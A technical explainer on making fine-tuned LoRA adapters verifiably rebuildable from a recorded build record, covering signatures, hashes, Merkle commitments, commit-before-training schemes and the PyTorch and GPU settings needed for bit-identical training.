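# Verifiable builds for fine-tuned AI adapters: rebuilding a signed adapter from its training inputs and checking that it is the one deployed

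## What a rebuild check is and what it can catch

An AI adapter is a small set of trained weights that a supplier adds to a large pretrained model, called the base model, whose own weights stay fixed. An adapter's build is verifiable if someone other than the supplier can repeat the training run from a full record of its inputs and compare the result bit for bit with the file the supplier shipped. The idea comes from software security, where for more than a decade developers have rebuilt published programs from their source code to check whether the published copies came from it.

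Suppose an insurer hires a supplier to fine-tune an open language model on 16,000 of its old claims letters. Some weeks later, the supplier sends an adapter file of under 14 megabytes, a digital signature, and the address of a service that the supplier runs. The signature is valid, but it doesn't show two other things the insurer wants to know, which are whether the adapter was trained on the agreed letters and nothing else, and whether the service uses that adapter to answer requests from the insurer's staff.

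Three separate questions are in play, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another:

- Did the supplier issue this file?
- Did the declared training produce it?
- Is it what is running?

A signature identifies who issued a model, which helps guard against impersonation. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. With such a token, a stranger could upload a malicious model under somebody else's name. But the paper notes that signing alone doesn't tell users how a model was produced. It also mentions press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. If the company had signed the damaged model, the signature would still have verified. A rebuild tests whether the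 declared training produces the signed model.

### The adapter and its arithmetic

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, big tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

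W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W takes k inputs to d outputs, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the correction is zero and the adapted model is identical to the base model.

The insurer's adapter has rank 16 and sits on a base model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. In each layer it corrects the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism (the part of a layer that relates the words of a text to one another). The number of trained values is the rank times the number of inputs for A, and the rank times the number of outputs for B.

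| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Values in A | Values in B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 | 65,536 | 16,384 | 81,920 |

That makes 212,992 values per layer and 6,815,744 over the 32 layers. At two bytes per value, the file is about 13.6 MB, compared with about 16 GB for the base model at the same precision. Training takes 1,000 steps of 16 sequences, each 2,048 tokens (word fragments) long. This is one pass through the 16,000 letters, or about 32.8 million tokens.

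Adapting only the query and value matrices follows Hu and colleagues, who did this at rank 4 and cut the saved file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. This is no longer the obvious choice, because Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters on the attention matrices alone learn markedly worse than adapters on the other large matrices of each layer, even with the same number of trained values. A supplier today may well adapt all the large matrices, which at rank 16 would make the file about six times as big. The check works the same way in either case.

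### What the supplier ships

The weights can't run on their own. PEFT, Hugging Face's software library for training adapters, saves them with a configuration file and a README, which isn't needed for loading. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the configuration can hold the rank, α, the list of adapted matrices and the name of the base model. PEFT uses that name to find the base model when it loads the adapter, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*.

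Two details matter for verification. First, a base model's name doesn't identify its exact bytes. The configuration has a field for the exact revision, but it is empty in both examples that Hugging Face prints. If the publisher uploads a new version under the old name, the same adapter will be applied to different base weights. Second, α is stored in the configuration, not in the weights file. Changing it from 32 to 64 doubles the size of the correction without changing the weights file.

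The signature and the check should therefore cover the whole bundle, or *model profile*: the adapter weights, their configuration, the exact identity of the base model, and the settings needed to run them. Suppliers name this bundle differently (checkpoint, adapter package, custom model) and lay it out differently, so a customer is better off going by its contents than its name. Hugging Face acknowledges that even for PEFT adapters "there is no generally agreed upon format".

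A model profile is enough to run an adapter but usually not enough to rebuild it. Hugging Face advises that people can omit configuration entries that only affect the starting values, because loading an adapter doesn't use them. A rebuild does need these entries. Hu and colleagues fill A with draws from a normal distribution, while according to Thinking Machines Lab, the standard PEFT setup draws from a uniform distribution whose width depends on the number of inputs. Two people could therefore use the same notation, rank and random seed but start from different numbers and finish with different adapters. These details belong in the *build record*, the list of every input and setting needed to repeat the training.

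### Hashes, signatures and reproducible builds

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that anyone can compute with a public procedure. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice equal hashes mean equal files. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 29.9 GB of files that make up Llama-3.1-8B, a base model of the size in the example, in about one second on a large server. The insurer can therefore identify the base model by its hash as easily as it can identify the adapter.

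Whatever the signature format, a supplier signs a file by combining the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key, which the supplier publishes, can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and for exactly those bytes.

The insurer lacks a link from the bytes back to the letters. Software developers have faced the same problem, since most people receive programs already compiled from source code into a form that machines can run but humans can't easily read. An attacker can tamper with the compiled program without changing the source code, and neither developers nor users are then likely to notice, according to Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes repeatable compilation across free software. The remedy is to make compilation repeatable. Under the standard definition, in the project's *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with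 the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". Artifacts are the outputs that matter, such as the program itself. Build logs don't usually count, and by the same reasoning an adapter's training logs needn't match either.

Meiklejohn and colleagues extend the comparison to machine learning: the training code corresponds to the source code, the data are among the dependencies, training is the build, and the trained model is the artifact. The analogy holds fairly well except for the role of hardware. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) includes hardware among the factors that jointly determine a trained model, down to the type of graphics processor (GPU), its driver and the way the processors connect. For ordinary software, the relevant environment is usually the versions of the dependencies,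 some settings and a few variables such as the system language, whereas the choice of chip can change the adapter that training produces.

The rebuild uses the existing base model as an input, so nobody has to retrain it. According to the notes in Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, participants at one of the project's meetings agreed that a process can be reproducible even when some of its inputs are not. However, the insurer learns nothing from a rebuild of the adapter about how the base model was made.

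The check requires identical bytes partly because comparing them takes almost no effort. Reproducible Builds' *Cryptographic checksums* also notes that a signature made for a file on one machine is equally valid for an identical file built on another. The insurer can therefore check the supplier's signature against its own rebuilt adapter, and if the signature verifies, the two files are the same.

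The other reason is that an exact comparison leaves nothing to judgement. It rejects even an adapter that differs from the signed one in the last digit of a few thousand values, which would presumably write the same letters. But if such differences were allowed, someone would have to decide how much is acceptable, and a supplier who knew the threshold could make changes that stay below it. *Hawkeye* (2026), which presents a method for reproducing GPU arithmetic exactly on ordinary processors, objects that "small enough" is a rule of thumb without formal guarantees, and that a malicious provider might use the slack for harmful changes too small to notice. Hatta would allow a stated tolerance, together with a statistical test, where the scale of the training makes exactness infeasible. That seems reasonable for a frontier model, but it is much harder to justify for an adapter of 13.6 MB.

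### What a rebuild can expose

Suppose the supplier billed for 1,000 steps and stopped at 600. The adapter would load, and it would probably write decent letters. The insurer would have a hard time telling from the answers alone. A rebuild runs on to step 1,000 and arrives at different weights. (A supplier who did no training at all would be easier to catch, since B would still contain nothing but zeros, unless they took the trouble to fill it with something.)

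Undeclared data leave a trace in the same way. If the supplier mixes in fifty letters from another client, each letter changes the update at the step where it is used, and every later step starts from changed weights. The comparison detects fifty letters out of 16,000 even if they have no visible effect on quality, because it checks only whether the rebuilt adapter matches the deployed one.

A rebuild also catches changes made after training. Someone at the supplier, or someone with access to its storage, could run the declared training faithfully and then edit the weights before signing. The training logs would all be genuine, but the signed file wouldn't match the rebuilt one because the declared training doesn't produce it. A rebuild would also catch a substituted file, such as last year's version or an adapter meant for a different client, even though its signature verifies because the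 supplier signed it, by accident or on purpose.

A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match. It might mean fraud, but a different library version or a forgotten setting also produces one, and these are probably far more common. A match is very unlikely to happen by luck, because all 6.8 million values have to agree in every bit. But it only connects the file to the build record. If the agreed letters contain a planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off), the rebuild will reproduce it.

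Someone also has to carry out the rebuild. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Reproducible Build* uses a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a build that an independent party has reproduced. If a supplier describes its training as reproducible, the insurer is still relying on the supplier's word until someone tests that claim.

A rebuild check does not examine the running service, so evidence about what is running has to come from the server. LoRA makes it easy to keep many adapters on one server and choose among them for each request, which Thinking Machines Lab counts among its practical advantages. But one wrong entry in the table that assigns requests to adapters can send the insurer's requests to another adapter. Some operators also add the correction BA into W permanently to save time on each request, which leaves no separate adapter in use on the server to hash.

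### Who can repeat the training

A build is defined as reproducible if *any party* can get the same bytes. Participants in the Reproducible Builds meeting were unhappy with this definition because a build may be reproducible for one person but not for another. They also observed that reproducibility is less useful when it requires a very specific environment, which for adapters usually means a particular GPU.

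Training is *deterministic* if it gives the same bits every time on the same hardware and software, and *bitwise reproducible* if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model whose training outsiders can audit step by step, draws this distinction and stresses that determinism does not imply reproducibility. A run can repeat exactly on one GPU but give different bits on another model of GPU, because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

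Standard tools offer only determinism. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official guidance for one of the main training frameworks, does not guarantee identical results across PyTorch releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. It describes how to limit the variation on one specific platform, device and release. NVIDIA, the chip maker, warns that the same matrix routine may not give bit-identical results on GPUs of different architectures, even with the same inputs. Suppliers may use these terms differently, so it is worth asking what they mean. For example, NVIDIA offers what it calls "GPU-to-GPU determinism" for some operations, which under the definitions above is a limited form of bitwise reproducibility.

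The difference determines who can do the check. If the training is only deterministic, the insurer needs the same type of GPU as the supplier used, running the same software. If it doesn't own one, it would have to rent one or pay a third party that has one, and in five years the chip may be hard to find. If the training is bitwise reproducible, the insurer can use whatever machine it has, provided the machine has enough memory and the arithmetic library supports it. Donaghy and colleagues support NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips and ordinary processors. Reproducibility across this hardware made their training cost about five times as much as an optimized conventional run.

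The restriction is less of a problem for adapters because training them takes little computation. Donaghy and colleagues trained on 400 billion tokens and consider it infeasible to replay the whole run on one machine, so they divide the audit by training step among many volunteers. The example adapter trains on about one twelve-thousandth as many tokens. Its base model is five times larger than theirs, but its training still requires only about one two-thousandth as much arithmetic. If the supplier recorded the GPU type, one customer can plausibly repeat all 1,000 steps on a single rented GPU of that type.

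## Recording the inputs before training starts

To repeat the training, the insurer needs the supplier's build record, much of which has to exist before the first training step. *Unpacking AI's black box*, an article by Grác and Ukrop from Red Hat's research group, points out that information about the training hardware and library versions is often available only while training runs. It is therefore safer for the training script to write the record than for someone to fill in a form a month later.

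For the example adapter, the record might look like this, with dots in place of hashes and version numbers:

```
base model      name, revision …, SHA-256 of every file …, bfloat16
tokenizer       SHA-256 …
chat template   SHA-256 …, date fixed at 2 November 2026
raw data        16,000 letters, Merkle root …
preprocessing   code revision …, SHA-256 of the finished tokens …
order           list of 16,000 positions, SHA-256 …
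sequences       one letter each, cut or padded to 2,048 tokens
loss            on the letter only, not on the instruction
adapter         rank 16, alpha 32, scaling alpha/r, dropout 0.05
                query and value matrices in all 32 layers
                A: uniform, SHA-256 …    B: zeros
optimizer       AdamW, betas 0.9 and 0.999, epsilon 1e-8,
                weight decay 0, gradient clipping at 1.0
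schedule        1,000 steps, 50 of warm-up to 2e-4, then linear to 0
precision       adapter and optimizer in float32, saved in bfloat16
seeds           starting values 11, order 12, dropout 13
batch           4 sequences x 4 accumulation steps x 1 GPU
hardware        1 NVIDIA H100 80 GB, driver …
software        container digest …, training code revision …
```

### Why each field can change the result

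Every update depends on the base model's weights, so training on a different revision gives a different adapter. Names don't reliably identify the weights. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) searched Hugging Face for adapters for two base models and sampled the results. Of the 62 adapters that loaded, 41 declared a different base model. Most of these may work well with the model they declare, but anyone who trusted the search results would have combined them with the wrong weights.

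One adapter's public page listed its base model as Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3. When researchers merged it into Llama 3.1 along with four sound adapters, the merged model scored 38.1% on a school mathematics test, compared with 61.5% when they merged only the four. Comparing outputs on ten short prompts had shown nothing unusual. Comparing hashes of the base model files would expose such a mix-up at once. Aharon and colleagues hash the base model's configuration and its first three weight files, but a build record should cover every file.

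The tokenizer turns text into numbered tokens, and the chat template adds the markers that separate an instruction from its reply. Together they determine which numbers reach the model. The code for AOSSIE's *OpenVerifiableLLM*, an open-source project for training language models that outsiders can rebuild, trained a tokenizer and saved its settings but didn't tokenize the dataset. A project issue warned that somebody could use a different tokenizer from the declared one, or alter the tokenized text before training. Recording a hash of the finished tokens lets anyone rebuilding the model detect either change.

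Some chat templates also insert the current date. Unless the record specifies which date to use, a rebuild in March will train on different text from the original run in November.

Preprocessing turns the insurer's files into tokens, through steps such as extracting text from PDFs, removing names and dropping duplicates. A new release of any library used can change the output slightly. A verifier who has the raw files, the code and a hash of the result can check this stage before paying for any GPU time. The loss setting also belongs in the preprocessing record, because training on the instruction as well as the letter would change every update.

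The order of the training examples matters because each update builds on the last. A seed for the shuffle may not be enough to reproduce that order. Hatta notes that the random numbers a run draws can also depend on how the system schedules parallel work. Saving the order itself is safer, and a list of 16,000 positions takes up only 32 kilobytes.

Packing puts several short texts into one sequence to save space. It changes which letters share an update and, depending on the settings, may let the model read one letter while learning from the next. Padding fills a short sequence with blanks that don't count toward the loss, but it changes the size of the matrices, which may change which routine the GPU library selects and how the results round.

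An adapter's rank and target matrices determine which values it contains. Aharon and colleagues allow for scaling the adapter's correction by either α/r or α/√r, depending on the configuration. With rank r = 16 and α = 32, the factor is 2 under the first formula and 8 under the second. Dropout switches off random parts of the adapter's input during training, so it needs its own seed. The record also contains a hash of matrix A's starting values, since a seed alone doesn't determine them.

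AdamW, the optimizer in the example, keeps two running averages for every trained value and divides one by the square root of the other, so its constants affect every step. The learning rate schedule has to include the planned length of the run. A supplier who plans 1,500 steps and stops at 1,000 uses a higher learning rate for most of the run than one who planned 1,000 from the start.

The remaining fields concern arithmetic. A number in bfloat16 has only two or three significant decimal digits, so the result depends on which quantities the run keeps in that format and which in float32, and on when it rounds the finished adapter for saving. The run could process the batch of 16 sequences as four groups of four, two groups of eight, or one sequence on each of 16 GPUs. These splits give the same average gradient in exact arithmetic, but they add the numbers in a different order, so the last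 digits differ.

The GPU model matters for the same reason. A container packages the training program with its libraries, so recording its digest, a hash of the whole package, covers most of the software. Recording only the container's name isn't enough, because its publisher can move the name to a newer version. The GPU driver needs its own entry because it is installed on the host machine, outside the container.

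A field in the training record can be filled in without identifying the input it is supposed to describe. The record in *feat* (ryoari, 2026), a small demonstration of verifiable fine-tuning proposed for OpenVerifiableLLM, had a "dataset_hash" entry that contained the label "synthetic_16x10_seed99" instead of a hash. An automated reviewer noticed that nothing tied the record to the actual data. The demonstration was only a sketch (its "fine-tuning" added 0.001 to every weight), but the same mistake would be easy to overlook in a supplier's record.

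### Committing to the data

For a verifier who receives all the letters, one hash of the whole archive would do. A *Merkle tree* is more useful when the supplier may have to show one letter without the others. Take four files, and write H for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The supplier first hashes each file:

h₁ = H(file 1), h₂ = H(file 2), h₃ = H(file 3), h₄ = H(file 4)

It then hashes the results in pairs, and finally the pair of pairs:

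h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The root is 32 bytes long, and changing any bit of any file changes it. To show that file 3 belongs to the set, the supplier provides file 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃ from the file, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result matches the published root. The verifier learns nothing about the other files except those two hashes. A proof for n records needs log₂ n hashes, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains in a scheme for valuing training data. For 16,000 letters, that is 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

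The bottom entries can include more than the text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds each example's source and licence and a hash that identifies its preprocessing. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking outsourced training, includes each record's position, so swapping two records also changes the root. An earlier paper, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), used a hash tree to record the training settings and the indices of the training examples. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a second kind of hash so that a verifier can check any fragment of the training data.

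Predictable text can be guessed from its hash. If the claims letters follow a standard form, someone who knows everything in a letter except the amount can try different amounts until the hash matches. To prevent this, the supplier can add a long random number to each letter before hashing it, and disclose that number only along with the letter.

A membership proof shows only that a letter is in the committed set. The verifier still has to rebuild the adapter to check that the training used that set, and needs the full list to check that a letter is absent from it.

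### Why the commitment should come before training

If the supplier could write the build record after training, it might look for inputs that fit the weights it already has. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe two ways to do this. A dishonest trainer can choose convenient starting weights, even the finished weights, or it can invent or reorder training examples so that the updates produce the weights it wants. Choi and colleagues therefore fix the starting weights and the data order in advance.

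Schemes that assume hardware noise rules out exact replay have to tolerate small differences in their checks. A bit-for-bit check makes it much harder to forge a training record with invented examples, because those examples would have to produce exactly the signed weights, and the verifier can easily confirm that the adapter's B matrix starts at zero.

But exact matching doesn't stop the supplier from training many adapters and choosing among them. The supplier could train forty on different subsets of the letters, with different seeds, and deliver the one that happens to do best on the insurer's acceptance test, along with that run's record. The rebuild would match, and the insurer would believe that the test score reflected the agreed procedure.

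Su and colleagues prevent this by having the customer publish the whole task before the supplier begins. The task includes Merkle roots of the starting model and the data, along with the training rules, seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numeric precision. Anyone can then work out the batch, random seed and learning rate for any step, so the supplier only has to run the training. The insurer could do the same here, since the letters are its own.

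If the supplier contributes data, it should publish the data's root where the supplier can't replace it unnoticed. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on tampering with audio training data, suggests using an append-only log and having the trainer compare the data with the published root before loading anything. AOSSIE also recommends putting the root in a public log before training, but claims only that this makes forgery harder.

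That modest claim seems right, because two gaps remain. The supplier could publish forty roots and later mention only one, so the insurer should receive the root directly and accept no other. A time-stamp also proves only that the root existed by a certain date, not that training came afterwards, so the supplier might have finished its forty runs the week before.

The insurer can close the second gap by choosing the random seed after it has received the data root and the rest of the settings. No earlier run could then have used that seed, which determines the starting values, the data order and the dropout. A supplier who reports a crash and asks for a new seed should have to explain what happened.

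Some tools make their commitment too late to help with this. *Training Provenance*, the documentation for ar.io's add-on to the experiment tracker MLflow, describes a signed commitment to a run's record as it stood when training finished. This makes later edits detectable, but it doesn't restrict what the supplier tried beforehand. A supplier could also use the add-on before training to commit to a dataset without publishing its contents.

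### Inputs that disappear or can't be shared

A rebuild needs inputs that are byte-for-byte identical to the originals. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, a description of the data is enough if a skilled person could use it to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but Hatta objects that substantially equivalent data won't produce identical weights. A single missing letter can therefore make the insurer's rebuild fail.

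Personal data is the most likely reason a supplier would have to delete training examples. The engineering blog post *Fine-Tuning Dataset Provenance* (tianpan.co, 2026) opens with a regulator asking which training examples came from users who have since withdrawn consent. According to the post, teams usually piece the answer together from old emails and an outdated README. If each entry in the Merkle tree has an identifier for the person concerned, the supplier can at least find the examples it has to delete.

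If a policyholder has a letter deleted that the training used at step 437, a rebuild from the start cannot go past step 436. If the supplier saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier can still replay the other nine 100-step segments, leaving only steps 401 to 500 unchecked. Each checkpoint must hold more than the weights, and AOSSIE includes the optimizer's state, the state of every random number generator, and the position in the schedule and the data. For the example adapter, the weights and optimizer averages take up about 82 MB in float32, so ten checkpoints fit in less than a gigabyte.

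However, the supplier may also have to delete the checkpoints and the adapter, because they may retain traces of the deleted letter. If the supplier retrains without the letter, the new adapter needs a new build record.

Licensed data may still exist but be unavailable to the verifier. Hatta adds that some text collected under legal exceptions for data mining can't be passed on either. The record can give the publisher, version and hash of such a collection, but the verifier then has to obtain its own copy or do the rebuild on the supplier's premises. Obtaining a copy is possible only while the publisher still offers that exact version.

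Data fetched live is easier to deal with if the supplier plans for it before training. If the preprocessing code looks up current repair prices on a website, the supplier should save the response, hash it and train from the saved copy. Without that copy, the rebuild will stop matching the original run at the first batch that used a price, and there is probably no way to fix it afterwards.

Base models can also disappear. The insurer can keep its own copy of the 16 GB in case a downloadable model is withdrawn. It can't hash or copy the weights of a model that is available only as a hosted service, and Hatta points out that the operator can change such a model or withdraw the service. Only the operator could repeat the training, and even the operator might not be able to after such a change.

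The whole record has to last as long as someone might want a rebuild. For the insurer, that is probably the adapter's working life plus the period in which policyholders can dispute a letter it wrote. Storage isn't much of an obstacle at this scale, but finding a working GPU of the right type may be. The best precaution is to rebuild the adapter on delivery, while all the inputs still exist, compare it with the delivered one, and keep the result. That result remains valid if inputs are later deleted, but someone who distrusts the first verifier won't be able to repeat the comparison.

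### What existing formats record

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) lists what went into a model, much as software vendors list the components of a program. Grác and Ukrop describe two main formats. One extends SPDX, a widely used format for listing software components, and is available for prototypes. Its fields include the energy used in training but not the amount of computation. The other, a draft led by the research organisation MITRE, is meant to support reproducibility as well as compliance and security, but its fields were not yet final when Grác and Ukrop wrote. They add that most users cannot check whether an AI-BOM matches the model they received.

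At present, an AI-BOM is more useful for licensing than for rebuilding. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) built a server cluster that loads a model only if a signed AI-BOM declares a permitted licence. The cluster refused a properly signed model whose AI-BOM declared version 3 of the GPL. The check relies on the declaration and requires no information about how the model was trained.

Sourcelume, an Apache Software Foundation project, records more detail about the data. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes one type of record for a dataset's origin, custody and licence, and another for a model's training. The training record refers to the dataset records, gives token counts and shares, and states whether disclosure is complete, partial or withheld. Nierbeck and Goodyear stress that Sourcelume doesn't certify any of these claims. The insurer could learn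 from these records that the supplier declared a second dataset. But they aren't enough for a rebuild, because a dataset's share of the tokens doesn't determine which examples were in the first batch.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a system for detecting tampering in media files to datasets and models. This could help show that an input is unaltered, but a verifier would still need the training settings.

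The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* argues that nobody can validate an AI-BOM by retraining, because training is non-deterministic and takes too many resources. Resources are little obstacle for an adapter that one rented GPU can retrain. As for non-determinism, AOSSIE reports that two independent runs on the same single-GPU setup produced identical weights.

OpenVerifiableLLM comes closest to a full build record. Its pipeline commits to the data in order and records the tokenizer settings, the training configuration, the software and hardware, and the complete state at each checkpoint. PyTorch's usual file format includes timestamps, so saving identical weights produced a different file each time. The project now hashes the weights themselves and stores them in safetensors, which doesn't have this problem.

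The project supports only single-GPU training so far, and its setup instructions are still changing. A supplier offering verifiable adapters today could reuse its list of fields, but would have to add the LoRA settings and write much of the recording code itself.

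## Getting identical weights twice on the same hardware

Two training runs with the same seeds, the same starting weights and the same letters in the same order can still produce different adapters, even on the same GPU. The seeds fix the random numbers used in training, but not the rounding in the arithmetic.

### Why the order of addition matters

Bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can hold only the even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, which lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties rounds it down to 256, and adding another 1 has no effect either. Adding the two ones to each other first gives a different answer:

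(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In float32, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, but 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. GPUs generally keep the running totals of bfloat16 matrix products in float32, which makes rounding errors much smaller than they would be in bfloat16 but doesn't remove them.

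Training consists largely of long sums. For every trained value, the run computes a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that value. In the example, each gradient for a group of four letters is a sum over up to 8,192 tokens, which a GPU splits among many threads. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's chips. Each thread adds up the numbers it holds, the threads in a group of 32 combine their subtotals, and then the groups combine theirs. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 8,191 additions in any order. If the numbers are added from left to right, each addition has to wait for the one before it, but in a balanced tree the longest chain of additions that depend on one another is only 13.

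When a sum is split across threads, the result varies if the pattern in which the threads combine their subtotals depends on something that changes between runs, such as which thread finishes first. If the pattern stays the same, the rounding errors do too, so the result is identical each time.

### How one bit becomes a different adapter

At the first training step, the contributions to the gradient of one value in a B matrix may nearly cancel, so that adding them in one order gives 0.0000001 and adding them in another gives −0.0000001. AdamW's first update in effect divides each gradient by slightly more than its absolute value, so the two runs move the value by about 91% of the learning rate in opposite directions. A gradient difference of 0.0000002 therefore becomes a weight difference of about 1.8 times the learning rate.

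At the next step, the changed value alters one layer's output, which feeds every later layer and so changes the gradients throughout the adapter. Gradient clipping can also spread a change in one gradient to all the others, because the run computes a single length from all 6.8 million gradients and divides every gradient by it if it exceeds 1.0. Saving the finished adapter in bfloat16 rounds away some of the smallest differences, but with so many values, some will still round to different numbers.

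According to earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite, runs that differ only in effects this small produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model can fail on individual examples it used to get right.

Even a small adapter can be affected by rounding differences in the base model's computation. To compute the gradients for the adapter in layer 1, the run has to process the text through all 32 layers and then pass the error signal back through them (the *backward pass*). The base model's weights don't change, but most of the arithmetic uses them, so a rounding difference in layer 30's attention can affect the adapter in layer 1.

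Keeping the base model fixed avoids some sources of nondeterminism, because the run never computes gradients for the fixed weights. In *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user found that some models no longer trained identically after an upgrade from version 2.8 to 2.12. The user traced this to a new routine for computing the gradients of the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The example adapter leaves that table fixed and never runs the routine, but an adapter that also learns new tokens might. A PyTorch developer replied that individual operations may or may not be deterministic by default, and that PyTorch guarantees determinism only when the user turns on its global switch. A script that repeats exactly without the switch may therefore stop repeating after the next upgrade.

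### The causes and their settings

The table gives the main settings for a run in PyTorch. Those that begin with PRIMUS belong to Primus, AMD's training toolkit.

| Cause of variation | Setting that removes it |
|---|---|
| Atomic additions | `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`; on AMD chips also `ROCBLAS_DEFAULT_ATOMICS_MODE=0` |
| Automatic kernel choice | `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False`; TunableOp off; in Primus, `PRIMUS_TURBO_AUTO_TUNE=0` |
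| Matrix-library workspace | `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` on NVIDIA chips |
| Attention backward pass | the global switch with `warn_only=False` |
| Data-loader workers | a seeded `generator` and a `worker_init_fn` that seeds each worker |
| Dropout | `torch.manual_seed(13)`, or no dropout |
| Hash ordering | `PYTHONHASHSEED=0`, before Python starts |
| Several GPUs | the same number and layout; `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` |
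| Resuming from a checkpoint | the complete saved state, restored at full precision |

These settings belong in the build record, because someone can set several of them outside the container, where its digest doesn't cover them.

**Atomic additions.** In an atomic addition, a thread adds its number to a shared total in memory. The hardware completes each addition before starting the next, so no number is lost, but the order of the additions varies. The global switch deals with most cases. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, it replaces an operation with a deterministic version where one exists and otherwise stops the program with an error. Many of the operations that still cause errors, such as certain kinds of pooling and image resizing, are used in image models. The switch doesn't detect every problem. For example, if a program writes different values to overlapping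 parts of memory, the order of the writes can still vary without causing an error.

**Automatic kernel choice.** A kernel is a routine that runs on a GPU. Several kernels can often do the same calculation, each adding in a different order, and some software times them and keeps the fastest. The timings are noisy, so the choice may change between runs even on the same machine, as PyTorch warns about convolutions. Language models rarely use convolutions, but the same can happen with matrix products. PyTorch (2026) describes TunableOp in its version 2.14 notes as a tool that times the available matrix routines for each matrix shape while the program runs. On an H100, individual shapes run at 0.66 to 1.57 times their usual speed with TunableOp, but the average barely changes, so a supplier loses little speed by leaving it off.

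`torch.compile` also runs timing tests when it compiles the model. Since PyTorch 2.10, the global switch stops the compiler from using those tests to choose how to arrange sums or whether to pad matrices. Primus turns compilation off altogether in its deterministic mode, according to AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*.

**Matrix-library workspace.** NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, uses scratch memory that can affect which routine it runs. An older version of PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* page lists two accepted settings for this memory, `:4096:8` (eight buffers of 4,096 kilobytes) and `:16:8` (eight buffers of 16 kilobytes). A rebuild should use the same setting as the original run.

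**Attention backward pass.** This is probably the easiest setting to get wrong. PyTorch's fast attention implementations are deterministic in the forward pass but, by default, not in the backward pass. There, FlashAttention uses atomic additions, and another fast implementation may split the work differently from run to run. The global switch makes both deterministic. It also disables a third implementation, from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, whose deterministic option PyTorch doesn't yet use.

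All of this depends on `warn_only` being False. Many people set it to True so that an unsupported operation won't stop a long run. According to PyTorch, the fast attention routines then print a single warning and keep using their non-deterministic code. A supplier could turn on deterministic mode, miss that warning in the log, and deliver an adapter that neither they nor anyone else can rebuild.

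Plain attention avoids the fast routines, and NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* describes using it throughout the company's TAO training toolkit. But it needs a lot of memory because it stores a score for every pair of tokens. With four sequences of 2,048 tokens and 32 attention heads, the example would have 537 million scores per layer. At two bytes each, they would take up about 1.1 GB per layer, or 34 GB over 32 layers if the run keeps them all for the backward pass, so FlashAttention with the switch on is a better choice for the example.

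Some of this knowledge is recent. In October 2025, drisspg (2025) corrected earlier advice on getting repeatable results from FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature for customised attention. The advice had been right for the forward pass but wrong for the backward pass. In release 2.13, PyTorch (2026) added a deterministic backward pass for FlexAttention's FlashAttention version, which fixes the order of writes in advance instead of using atomic additions. According to the release notes, this adds effectively no overhead, but their figure of 0.2% is for preparing the attention mask, not for a whole training step.

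**Data-loader workers** are separate processes that prepare batches while the GPU is busy. If they shuffle or alter examples at random, each worker needs its own fixed seed. PyTorch's seed doesn't cover Python's and NumPy's random number generators, so those need seeds too if the workers use them. In the example, the build record already contains the tokens and their order, so the workers do nothing random.

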